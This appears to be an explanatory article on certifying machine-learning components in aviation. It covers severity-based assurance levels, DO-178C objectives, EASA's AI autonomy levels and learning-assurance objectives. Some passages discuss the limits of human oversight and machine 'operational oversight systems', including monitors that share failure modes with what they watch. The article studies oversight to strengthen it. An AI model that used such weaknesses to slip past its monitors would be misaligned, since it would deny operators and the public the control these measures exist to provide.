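# Grading assurance rigor by criticality and autonomy level for machine learning components

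## What does it mean to grade assurance by criticality?

Safety assurance is the work of showing, before a system enters service, that it is acceptably safe. In aviation, the car industry and several other fields, regulators grade this work by criticality, meaning how severe the consequences are if a function fails or misbehaves. A flight control computer therefore needs far more proof than a cabin reading light. Each part receives an assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must specify, build and check it.

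Regulators developed this method for conventional equipment and hand-written software. They are now extending it to components that contain machine learning (ML) models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. It could also be used to govern frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers sort these models mainly by their capabilities.

The Aerospace Industries Association argues in *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) that proportionate measures direct the most effort to the greatest concerns and prevent complacency. This argument does not specify what "more rigor" consists of, which is less obvious for software than for a pump.

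### Why design errors need a different kind of proof

A hydraulic pump fails because it wears, cracks or overheats. A manufacturer can run a few hundred pumps, divide the number of failures by the total hours run, and predict fairly well how often a pump will fail. An aircraft designer can also fit two pumps, since two sound pumps rarely break on the same flight.

Software does not wear out, but it can contain mistakes from the first day. If a programmer mishandles negative altitudes, every copy of the program has the same mistake. It has no effect on most flights, but it affects every aircraft that descends towards an airport below sea level. A second computer running the same program would fail in the same way at the same moment. The fault can also lie in the requirement, even if the programmer implemented it perfectly.

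The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes failures from development errors in its advisory circular for large airplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A failure is an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended. A development error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation that may cause a failure. Engineers have traditionally found such errors in simple systems by testing exhaustively. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex or highly integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states they can enter, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Developers of those systems may instead use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors. The severity of the possible effects determines how rigorous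 that work should be.

It is hard to show by testing alone that software fails very rarely, because the running time required becomes impractical. If a program fails at random with a small probability *p* per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* hours is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs that chance to fall to 5%, which happens when *pn* is about 3. A target of one failure in a thousand hours takes about 3,000 hours of failure-free running. Aviation's target for the worst outcomes, one failure in a billion hours, takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The tests must also resemble real operation, and a change to the program puts the earlier hours in doubt.

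Regulators can use measured reliability to judge how often something fails, and process rigor to judge how carefully people made it and looked for mistakes. These two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on process rigor, while engineers allocate numerical safety targets only to hardware items.

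### From a function to an assurance level

Grading starts with the aircraft's functions, before anyone considers which hardware or software will perform them. In a functional hazard assessment, safety engineers list the functions and identify how each could be lost or malfunction. Each result is a failure condition, which is a condition caused by failures or errors that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people. The engineers take into account the phase of flight, the weather and other adverse circumstances, then assign each failure condition a severity class. The class determines how rare the condition must be and sets the function's development assurance level (DAL), which in aviation ranges from A, the most rigorous, to E.

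The table combines the FAA classes and probabilities with the corresponding DALs listed by Rapita Systems, a company that sells software verification tools.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No target | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
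| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, distress and possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The probability is an average per flight hour across the whole fleet. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Because the limits are stated as "about" a given figure, a calculated value can still count as compliant if it is up to three times the hazardous or catastrophic figure, or up to twice the major one. The applicant does not need to calculate a probability for minor conditions.

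The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those to the design of aircraft systems. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every such failure condition proved onerous, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft would have no more than a hundred of them and divided the limit equally, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The figure is still used because aircraft that meet it, along with the rest of the guidance, have had an acceptable record in service. The FAA does not treat it as a forecast or a goal for accident rates.

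A low calculated probability is also not enough by itself. A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is calculated to be, with narrow exceptions such as a failure so physically implausible that the regulator agrees it will never happen. If experience shows that a supposedly negligible failure condition does occur, a favourable calculation does not make the design acceptable.

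Engineers pass the DAL down from the function to the hardware and software that carry it out. The level of a single item is its item development assurance level (IDAL). Air traffic management has two parallel scales, the software assurance level (SWAL) and, for software in ground systems, the assurance level (AL). On both, 1 is the most rigorous grade. In its concept paper on Level 1 and 2 machine learning applications, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) groups IDAL D, SWAL 4 and AL 5 together when it sets limits on ML. The grade for cars, the automotive safety integrity level, also takes account of how often a hazardous situation arises and whether the driver can control it.

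Severity determines both the DAL and the probability target, but, as Pai makes clear, the two address different types of concern. A table that lists probabilities beside DALs is easy to misread as showing that Level A software has a failure rate below one in a billion hours, which nobody has measured. At the end of a project, the safety engineers confirm that the developers worked at the assigned level of rigor and, separately, that the hardware met its probability target.

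Pai works through an example from failure conditions to a target for the ML component. An aircraft taxis around an airport with a forward-facing camera. An ML component looks for "No Entry" signs in the images, and the system warns the crew if they are approaching a restricted area. The two relevant failure conditions are that the crew gets no warning and does not know it, and that the warning malfunctions. Both are classed as minor (usually DAL D), for which the target is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai then uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to the failure condition, to allocate part of the allowance to missed signs: 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The average flight is assumed to last four hours and encounter two such signs, so the ML component's target is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴.

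Missing a "No Entry" sign is classed as minor because the pilot is still looking out of the window and remains the main protection, with the system as an extra layer for a distracted crew. Criticality therefore depends on where a function is used as well as what it does. If the same detector were installed where no pilot is watching, the severity class could rise, and the DAL with it, even though the software is unchanged.

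### What a higher level adds

DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, puts the levels into effect for airborne software. It lists objectives that a developer must show have been met to gain approval. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who uses the standard should satisfy all the objectives for the assigned level, so a strong result on one does not make up for a gap in another. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the person who did the work must verify it.

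| Software level | Objectives | With independence, usual count | With independence, Rapita Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 18 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 2 | 5 |

Level E has no objectives. The totals of 71, 69, 62 and 26 for Levels A to D are the same across sources, but the counts of objectives requiring independence differ. Rapita Systems lists three more at every level, so the increases from level to level are the same in both counts. DO-178C has three objectives on liaison with the certification authority that apply unchanged from Level D to Level A. Treating those three differently could explain the gap, but neither count includes a breakdown that would confirm this.

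In *Explicate '78*, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) rewrote DO-178C as an explicit argument, level by level, from the claim that the software is acceptably safe down to the evidence. Their argument makes the purpose of the extra objectives clearer. At Level D, a developer shows that the high-level requirements properly reflect what the larger system needs from the software and that the finished program satisfies those requirements, but the layers in between go largely unexamined.

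Most of Level C's 36 additional objectives come from examining those layers. The developer must now check the low-level requirements, the software architecture and the source code, and the tests must execute every statement in the program (statement coverage).

Level B adds only seven objectives. Three concern compatibility with the computer on which the software will run, three concern whether requirements and code are verifiable, and the last is decision coverage, which requires the tests to take every branch point in the program both ways. The larger change is in who does the checking, because thirteen verification objectives now need independence, including those for the accuracy of the algorithms and the compliance of the source code with its low-level requirements.

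Level A adds only two more objectives. One is a stricter form of coverage, in which tests show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The other is a check on any machine code that the developer cannot trace back to the source code. Level A also requires a second person for twelve more objectives. From Level C to Level A, the total number of objectives grows by nine, and the number that need a second person grows by 25.

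Holloway and Graydon looked for the reasons why DO-178C's objectives, in the numbers it sets, should be enough for a hazardous function or a catastrophic one. They often found none, either in the standard or in the companion document that explains it. In many places the best they could write was that satisfying the listed objectives is sufficient for the level. They also note that the standard depends on a separate safety process to get the system's requirements right. The graded objectives may well be sound, but they rest on the judgement of experienced committees who had a particular kind of software in mind.

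### Why a trained model fits badly

An ML component is the part of a system that contains a trained model and the processing before and after it. EASA calls this an AI/ML constituent and defines it as a bounded collection of hardware and software items, at least one of which contains an ML model. The other items can compensate for the model's errors. In the taxiing example, conventional code prepares the camera images, a neural network reports a sign or no sign for each image, and more conventional code confirms a sign only if enough of twelve results agree, so the component can still be right when the network misses the sign in one image.

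DO-178C works well enough for the conventional code on either side, but the ML component in the middle causes problems, starting with tracing. In ordinary software, a developer splits each high-level requirement into low-level ones, writes code for each, and keeps a record connecting every requirement to its code and tests, so a reviewer can check why any line is there. For the sign detector, the top requirement, to recognise a "No Entry" sign from up to 85 metres away, is easy to write. But nobody can write the next layer down, the rules for which arrangements of pixels make a sign, which is the reason for using ML. Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights, and no particular weight corresponds to a particular requirement.

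A developer can satisfy the letter of the standard by writing a low-level requirement to run the network with exactly the given weights, tracing it to the source code and verifying it flawlessly. That proves that the computer runs the network faithfully, but not that the network can recognise a sign through a wet lens. The Aerospace Industries Association warns against this shortcut. A nearly defect-free implementation of a model can look sufficient, but risk also comes from the training data and the development environment.

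Code coverage is also less informative for neural networks than for hand-written programs. In a hand-written program, programmers put different cases in different branches, so an unexecuted branch usually means an untested case. A typical image-recognition network performs much the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever the image. One photograph of an empty taxiway will execute nearly every statement, and a tester could reach full statement coverage without showing the network a sign. Some networks contain simple comparisons that a tester could count as decisions, but these do not correspond to cases that anyone wrote down, so a test suite could exercise all of them without covering rain, glare or a half-hidden sign.

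SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing software, hardware and system standards were compatible with ML and outlined what a new standard would need. EASA considers that engineers can still set requirements for the whole system, assess hazards and assign assurance levels as before, and that only the design layers that depend on learning need substantially different methods. For those layers, it proposes learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data, the training and the trained model to show that the model performs adequately on operational data it has not seen before.

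Trained models also disturb the old division between process rigor and measured reliability. A model that no longer learns in service is deterministic: the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. Its mistakes are thus systematic, like those of other software. Yet the images arrive in an unpredictable order, and some are commoner than others, so it makes sense to ask how often the model will be wrong. Pai defines the probability of failure as

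Pr(*f*(x) ≠ y) = Σ **1**(x) · Pr(x),

where *f*(x) is the model's answer to the input x, y is the correct answer, **1**(x) equals 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr(x) is how often the input turns up. The sum runs over every input in the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the component is supposed to work.

Half of that formula describes the operating conditions. Suppose a detector fails on every sign it encounters in heavy rain and on no others. Its failure probability is 10⁻³ at an airport where one encounter in a thousand happens in heavy rain, but 10⁻¹ at an airport where one in ten does, even though its weights and certificate are the same. Relying on a measured error rate therefore requires an accurate description of the conditions behind it.

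Conventional software has systematic errors too, and the same formula could apply to it. But its developers expect to fix the bugs they find and deliver a product with no known errors that matter to safety, whereas a trained model normally has some remaining error rate on new data. It would be odd to certify a model and ignore that rate, and Pai expects regulators to require both a DAL and a numerical target for ML components. This looks feasible for the sign detector, since by the earlier arithmetic a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 independent and representative trials without a miss. But Pai also points out that current guidance does not explain how to turn a safety target for the aircraft into a performance requirement for a model.

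### Autonomy as a second basis

Besides criticality, EASA classifies AI systems by autonomy, on a scale from assisting a human to acting without one. Criticality is how much harm follows if a function fails, and autonomy is how much of the decision and the action the system takes over from a person. A system can rank high on one and low on the other. One that only advises a pilot can be highly critical if the pilot has no other source for the information, and one that acts alone can be trivial if nothing depends on it.

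In practice, criticality and autonomy tend to rise together. The taxiing system in Pai's example can also apply the brakes by itself, though the worked example leaves that function out. The warning is classified as minor because a pilot sees it and decides what to do. Removing the pilot would give the system more authority and also remove the protection that kept the severity low.

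## How does EASA grade an AI system by its authority?

EASA's grade for autonomy is the AI level, which rises as a system takes over more of the decision and the action from people.

EASA (2024) set out the scheme in Issue 02 of its concept paper, which gives guidance for Level 1 (assistance to humans) and Level 2 (human-AI teaming). The paper describes Level 3 (advanced automation) only enough to show where Level 2 ends. The guidance helps applicants prepare for later rules but is not binding.

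### Who decides, who acts and who can intervene

EASA starts from a model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which divides the work people share with machines into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing between options, and carrying out the choice. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. A later research project, HARVIS, separated machines that support a person in one of these functions from machines that perform it automatically. EASA keeps that distinction, then divides the automatic functions by how much control the user retains.

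The scale depends on what EASA means by authority, which is the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. An automatic function can be:

- **directed**, if the user can monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action;
- **supervised**, if the user can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions with relative independence while both work from a shared picture of the situation;
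- **safeguarded**, if the user can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it, after an alert;
- **non-supervised**, if no user takes part in the operation.

| AI level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps the user acquire and analyse information | Full | A tool that drafts hazard scenarios for a safety analyst |
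| 1B, human assistance | Helps the user decide | Full | A cockpit tool that compares options for the crew |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, with the user directing its decisions | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a human pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, with a user who can override it | Limited, upon alerting | A fleet of drones with one remote operator |
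| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | An air taxi that nobody monitors in flight |

At Level 1A, a system may sort information, combine it or make predictions from it, but the user works out what to do. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes one such tool, HaGen, which uses a large language model to draft plausible combinations of hazards from reports in a US database of aviation incidents. A safety analyst reviews and classifies each scenario and decides whether to accept it before it enters any document relevant to certification. HaGen's developers therefore place it at Level 1A.

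Level 1B begins when the system helps the user choose a course of action, even if there are only two options. In EASA's example, the system suggests a radio frequency and the pilot confirms or amends it. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a more ambitious product, FOR-DEC AI, which organises operational information for a crew, compares their options and identifies uncertainty. Organising information would be 1A, but comparing options makes it 1B, even though the pilot still decides. The two levels can be hard to tell apart. An analyst accepts or rejects HaGen's suggestions much as a pilot confirms or amends a frequency, and the main difference is that the analyst uses a hazard scenario as material for an analysis, while the pilot acts on the frequency.

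At Level 2A, the system carries out decisions automatically. For example, it might continue an automatic landing at decision height, where the crew must either land or go around. The pilot can still go around after the system decides to land. Level 2A also includes an assistant that configures the aircraft for the approach once the pilot decides to begin it.

EASA is not entirely consistent about where Level 1 ends. According to its overview, the user carries out every action at Level 1. But according to a note in the detailed guidance, a Level 1 system can act automatically, and this does not affect its classification. A system that carries out a choice the pilot has just made could therefore be 1B or 2A. It should be classified as 2A, because EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

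Levels 2A and 2B differ most visibly in how the pilot and the system divide tasks. At 2A, the designers decide in advance which tasks the system performs in each phase of flight, whereas at 2B the pilot and the system can redistribute tasks during the flight. EASA describes a descent in which the system manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot manages attitude and trim. Only one of them can perform a given task at a time, so the pilot does not operate the throttle. A virtual co-pilot on an aircraft with a reduced crew could discuss a change of plan in ordinary language and then take on different tasks. At both levels, the designers fix the full set of tasks the system can be given, so a system built to manage altitude cannot acquire other functions during the flight.

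Level 3A begins when the user can no longer intervene in every decision or action. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. At 3B, no user is in the loop. Issue 02 gives no example, but Eding Yi suggests in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that air taxis may be among the first passenger aircraft to fly without a pilot on board who makes or supervises every operational decision. An air taxi would be 3A if someone on the ground could override it after an alert, and 3B if nobody could.

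### Grading a whole system

Under Objective CL-01, the applicant proposes an AI level and justifies it. EASA asks applicants to consider the high-level tasks that people perform with the system, not to split it into small functions. Pai's sign detector, the taxiing example from the discussion of criticality, shows why. The crew uses it to learn that a restricted area lies ahead and then decides what to do, so the warning is 1A. The labelling function on its own would look like 3B, because the neural network labels each camera image without anyone checking the label.

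Automatic braking would raise the system to at least 2A, because a system takes the highest AI level that any of its capabilities reaches. The system would keep that level even on a flight where the crew had switched the braking off. A level of automation, by contrast, can change during a flight when the crew selects another mode or equipment fails.

The classification also depends on where the applicant draws the system boundary. EASA excludes tasks that belong to other systems or subsystems without ML. If a conventional brake controller acts on the detector's output, an applicant could argue that braking falls outside the classification, even though a false detection would still stop the aircraft. Considering the high-level task should rule out this argument, since the crew would experience the detector and the brakes as a single function.

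### What a higher AI level adds

At every level, EASA expects applicants to describe the application fully and to assess its safety, security and ethics. The AI level and the assurance level determine how much further guidance applies on AI assurance, human factors and mitigating remaining risks. The AI level matters most for human factors, because it describes what a person has to do with the system.

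The applicant defines the relationship between the users and the system early. Under Objective CO-01, the applicant lists the intended users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, and states what kind of teaming each will have with the system (none, cooperation or collaboration). Under Objective CO-04, the applicant provides a concept of operations, which describes in detail how people will use the system, including how it shares tasks with each user. Its scenarios should include cases in which the system performs badly.

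People who use a system's output during operations need understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produced its results, with suitable detail and timing. EASA calls this operational explainability. The right amount of information depends on who is using it. An engineer looking for the cause of an error may want to examine a model's inner workings, but these would be useless to a pilot deciding whether to change course. Pilots need enough information to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has done.

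Further needs appear as the system gains authority:

| Level at which the need appears | What the system must support |
|---|---|
| 2A | Feedback to the user on the decisions and actions that the system carries out |
| 2B | A shared picture of the situation |
| 2B | Two-way communication about goals and strategy |
| 2B | Real-time changes to who performs which task |

The pilot's needs follow from EASA's definitions of cooperation and collaboration, and the guidance on human-AI teaming turns them into detailed objectives. A pilot who confirms a suggested frequency mainly needs to see the suggestion and judge whether it is right. A pilot who shares a descent with a virtual co-pilot also needs to know who controls the throttle, what the system will do next and whether it has registered a change of plan. EASA describes the system as having a "situation representation" and avoids claiming that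 it is aware of anything. It uses "shared situation awareness" as a convenient name for the match between that representation and the pilot's understanding.

Each new capability can fail in new ways. A virtual co-pilot could misinterpret a spoken instruction, or hand back the throttle while the pilot believes the co-pilot is still managing the speed. A system that only suggests frequencies cannot fail in either way. The human-factors guidance therefore also covers interface style, error management and the handling of system failures.

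### Low authority can go with high criticality

A low AI level does not imply a low assurance level. One of EASA's use cases is detecting damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. Suppose a tool marks suspicious areas and an inspector decides whether each part is fit to fly. Under EASA's tests, the tool is 1A because it only adds to the inspector's information. But if the tool fails to mark a crack and the inspector looks closely only at marked areas, the inspector would have full authority to reject the part but no reason to do so, and the part could go back into service and break.

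The risk therefore also depends on how much people rely on the output. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It says that a tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool should have qualification that matches the risk.

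Reviewing each output does not always verify a tool's work fully, because the review can miss what the tool left out. HaGen's analysts can reject an implausible hazard scenario, but to catch a missing one they would have to search for hazards themselves before looking at the tool's list. An inspector would likewise have to search independently for cracks the tool did not mark. Tools at 1A and 1B can therefore cause harm through omissions, and the user's authority over the final decision gives little protection against this.

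### The pilots' objection

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, responds that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority. It cautions against rules that could be read as granting AI systems operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical contexts. It argues that the technology is not yet mature enough and that people cannot understand or track how some systems make decisions.

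Taken literally, this would rule out level 2B and above, since the user of a 2B system has only partial authority. It is less clear whether it would rule out level 2A. By EASA's definition, the pilot keeps full authority over an automatic landing because the pilot can cross-check and override each decision. But the landing continues unless the pilot intervenes, and pilots may reasonably object to having a lack of intervention treated as approval.

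According to its comments in Halldale, EASA classifies AI systems by their authority and uses safety impact as a further criterion for adjusting the assurance requirements. It also plans to limit how critical AI systems may be at first, and to prevent safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. This would allow AI systems to hold some authority where a failure would do less harm, and regulators could learn from the experience.

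The association also wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. That is reasonable, but it does not support a complete ban on machine authority, because conventional flight control software on many airliners already limits what a pilot can command, for example to prevent a stall. The association's better argument is that neural networks are opaque. Engineers can trace the stall limit to a written requirement and check the code that enforces it, but they cannot do the same for a neural network's decision to continue a landing.

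### When the human has too little time

Under the 2A definition, the user has full authority to override the system, but this is little help if they cannot do so in time. On a normal approach, an airliner descends at about 12 feet per second, so at a decision height of 100 feet it is about eight seconds from the runway. If the system then wrongly decides to land, the pilot must notice the mistake, take control and stop the descent within that time.

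Remote supervision also makes the operator's workload a problem. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, each drone raises an alert about once an hour, and each alert takes a minute to resolve. The operator is busy for 20 minutes of every hour, so about one alert in three arrives while another still needs attention. If a storm triggers all 20 alerts at once, the last drone waits 19 minutes. These figures assume that the alerts work, but a model that misreads its surroundings without any sign of uncertainty may raise no alert. A 3A operator who depends on alerts would then not know to intervene.

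More operators would shorten the queue but remove much of the reason for automating the fleet. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about supervision in general, drawing on human-factors research and management theory. The more automated a process is, the less people can monitor it without defeating the purpose of automating it. As automation grows, they move from controlling the process moment by moment to setting it up beforehand and checking it afterwards.

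*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent. A company might also use the overseer's presence as a reason to provide fewer safeguards elsewhere. The warning is relevant to EASA's Level 2, where the user remains accountable for the operation throughout, including during those eight seconds.

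For software agents, *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends asking for confirmation before high-impact actions and providing a way to undo them where possible. An agent can hold an irreversible step until someone approves it, while continuing with work that does not depend on it. Aviation can use this method for some decisions, such as a change of route during cruise, but not at 100 feet, because the aircraft keeps descending while the system waits for approval.

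EASA acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For the automatic landing, an applicant could use simulator trials to measure how often pilots catch a wrong decision and recover safely. If pilots often fail to do so, the safety assessment should not treat the pilot as a reliable barrier, regardless of what the AI level implies about authority.

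### Level 0 and Level 3 in the 2026 draft

On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 and to operations where the user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge.

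The scale now also includes a Level 0, which EASA describes as automated acquisition and analysis of information with no direct user interaction and no link to decision-making. Issue 02 had no obvious place for such a system below 1A. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a summary of the draft's opening chapters (2026), the boundary between Level 0 and Level 1 depends only on whether a user deals directly with the system. Authority is the same at both levels, since the system makes no decisions at either. A Level 0 system still needs its own safety assessment. For example, a model that filters engine data in the background might discard readings that a maintenance engineer later needs. The definition doesn't specify whether that would count as a link to decision-making.

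For Level 3, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, as with the drone operator. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the person monitoring the system. EASA intends both forms to satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The draft also proposes a lower assurance level for some systems that make operations safer overall.

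Delegated oversight could solve the problem of speed, since a machine can react within a fraction of a second. Its value would depend on how independent the monitor is of the system it watches. If they share a camera, heavy rain could blind both. If the monitor contains a model trained on similar data, it may make the same mistakes, and it will need its own assurance. Conventional code would be easier to verify, and it can be useful where checking an action is simpler than choosing one. For example, a short program can confirm that a drone remains inside its permitted area, however the drone selects its route. A program that recognises every poor decision to land would be much harder to write.

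Delegating oversight to a machine also raises a legal difficulty, because Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons. Regulators would have to explain how a machine monitor satisfies that requirement, perhaps by pointing to the people who design it, set its limits and review its record.

Ryan reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposed rules, and that a second proposal would apply those rules to individual areas of aviation. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects the first at Level 3B in 2050.

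Responsibility for an AI system's decisions and actions is also unsettled. In Issue 02, EASA considered that Levels 1 and 2 do not affect existing accountability, but expected the transfer of authority at Level 3 to need specific treatment. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still says that authorities should ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation.

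## How does the assurance level change what an ML component must show in aviation?

The AI level mainly affects how a system has to work with its users, while the assurance level has more effect on what a developer must prove about the trained model. In Chapter D of Issue 02, EASA lists its objectives in a table and marks how far each applies at each assurance level.

### One set of objectives, three grades

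The assurance level determines whether an applicant must satisfy an objective with independence, must satisfy it without independence, or may choose whether to satisfy it. EASA's table has five columns, which align the scales for aircraft (DAL), air traffic management software (SWAL) and ground systems (AL). Each row below represents one of those columns and shows the grades EASA is initially willing to accept for ML.

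| DAL | SWAL | AL | Accepted for ML at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | None |
| B | – | 2 | None |
| C | 2 | 3 | DAL C only |
| – | 3 | 4 | SWAL 3 and AL 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | DAL D, SWAL 4 and AL 5 |

As in DO-178C, a higher assurance level brings more objectives and more checking by a second person, but the wording of each objective is the same at every level. For example, objective LM-13 is to verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions. The level determines whether the applicant has to do this and whether someone else has to verify the work, but not how robust the model must be.

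That figure comes from DA-02 and LM-02. Under DA-02, the applicant captures the wider system's safety requirements for the ML component, and under LM-02 the applicant sets metrics and acceptable levels for robustness, stability, bias and variance. A developer with a lenient requirement could therefore satisfy LM-13 at a high assurance level, while one with a strict requirement could fail it at a low level. EASA's scheme keeps the old separation between process rigor and measured performance, although for ML both concern the same model.

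A second set of marks shows whether each objective applies from AI Level 1A upwards, from 1B upwards, from 2A upwards, or only at 2B. Giving a system more authority can therefore add objectives but never removes one. For a safety-critical 1A system, the assurance levels of its items determine the work required. Security objectives can vary further in sectors that have their own security assurance levels.

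### What five of the objectives involve

Objectives DM-08 and LM-16 both concern completeness. Under DM-08, the applicant confirms that the operational design domain (ODD) and the data sets are appropriate, and under LM-16, that the verification of the trained model is complete. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps within the ODD, and suggests dividing the domain into hypercubes. Each hypercube covers a small range of every parameter, such as one band each of distance, visibility and sun angle. The developer can then check whether each hypercube holds enough data and whether the model behaves stably there.

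The number of boxes grows quickly as parameters are added. Four parameters with ten bands each make 10,000 boxes, so at 100 images per box the developer needs a million images. Eight parameters make 100 million boxes and require 10 billion images. The developer can leave out combinations that cannot occur, such as bright sunlight at midnight, with a justification. Even so, proving completeness becomes a serious engineering problem with only a few parameters.

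LM-04 requires quantifiable generalisation bounds. A model can do well on its training images partly by fitting their accidents, and then do worse on new ones. A generalisation bound limits that loss. It typically has the form

E(new) ≤ E(training) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where E is the error rate and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The margin ε shrinks as the number of training examples grows and widens for more flexible models, which can fit more of the accidents. Under a companion objective, LM-14, the applicant verifies the bound on test data that played no part in training.

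Testing gives a simpler bound, because the model is already fixed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on *n* independent test images lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)) of the true rate, again with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 images and δ = 5%, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, though how much the theoretical bounds help with large networks is an open question.

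To meet LM-11, a developer analyzes the stability of the learning algorithm, which is a property of the training process. The developer could leave out a small part of the data, train again and compare the two models. If they disagree on many images, the good results of the model submitted for approval may be partly due to luck. LM-12 concerns the stability of the finished model, meaning that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output everywhere in the ODD.

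*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space, and that this has led researchers to formal verification. An early tool, Reluplex, turns a neural network into a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and searches for an input that violates a stated property. If the search finds none, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Researchers used Reluplex to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks took only five numbers as input, whereas a camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

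LM-13 covers conditions such as a wet lens, a low sun or a faulty sensor. The developer's choice of conditions matters a great deal, and having a second person check it can help substantially. The table gives examples of mistakes an independent verifier might find under each of the five objectives.

| Objective | What the applicant does | What a second person might find |
|---|---|---|
| DM-08 | Confirms that the ODD and data sets are appropriate | An operating condition that nobody thought to collect |
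| LM-04 | Provides generalisation bounds | Thousands of near-identical video frames counted as independent |
| LM-11 | Analyses the stability of the learning algorithm | Training runs with poor results that the analysis leaves out |
| LM-13 | Verifies robustness in adverse conditions | Only conditions that the model already handles well |
| LM-16 | Confirms that verification is complete | A weak region that a good average conceals |

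EASA's grade for independence concerns who does the checking, so a verifier who uses the same images and test scripts as the developer may still repeat the developer's oversights. For an ML component, new test data could help more than a different verifier.

### When a developer can only partly meet an objective

DO-178C leaves little room for meeting objectives only in part. EASA's scheme leaves more, because EASA expected some learning assurance objectives to be hard to meet. Under SRM-01, the applicant judges whether the evidence on learning assurance and explainability is sufficient or whether the system needs another layer of protection, which EASA calls safety risk mitigation. For example, the system might monitor the component's output and switch to a conventional backup when the output looks wrong, or it might let the user turn the function off.

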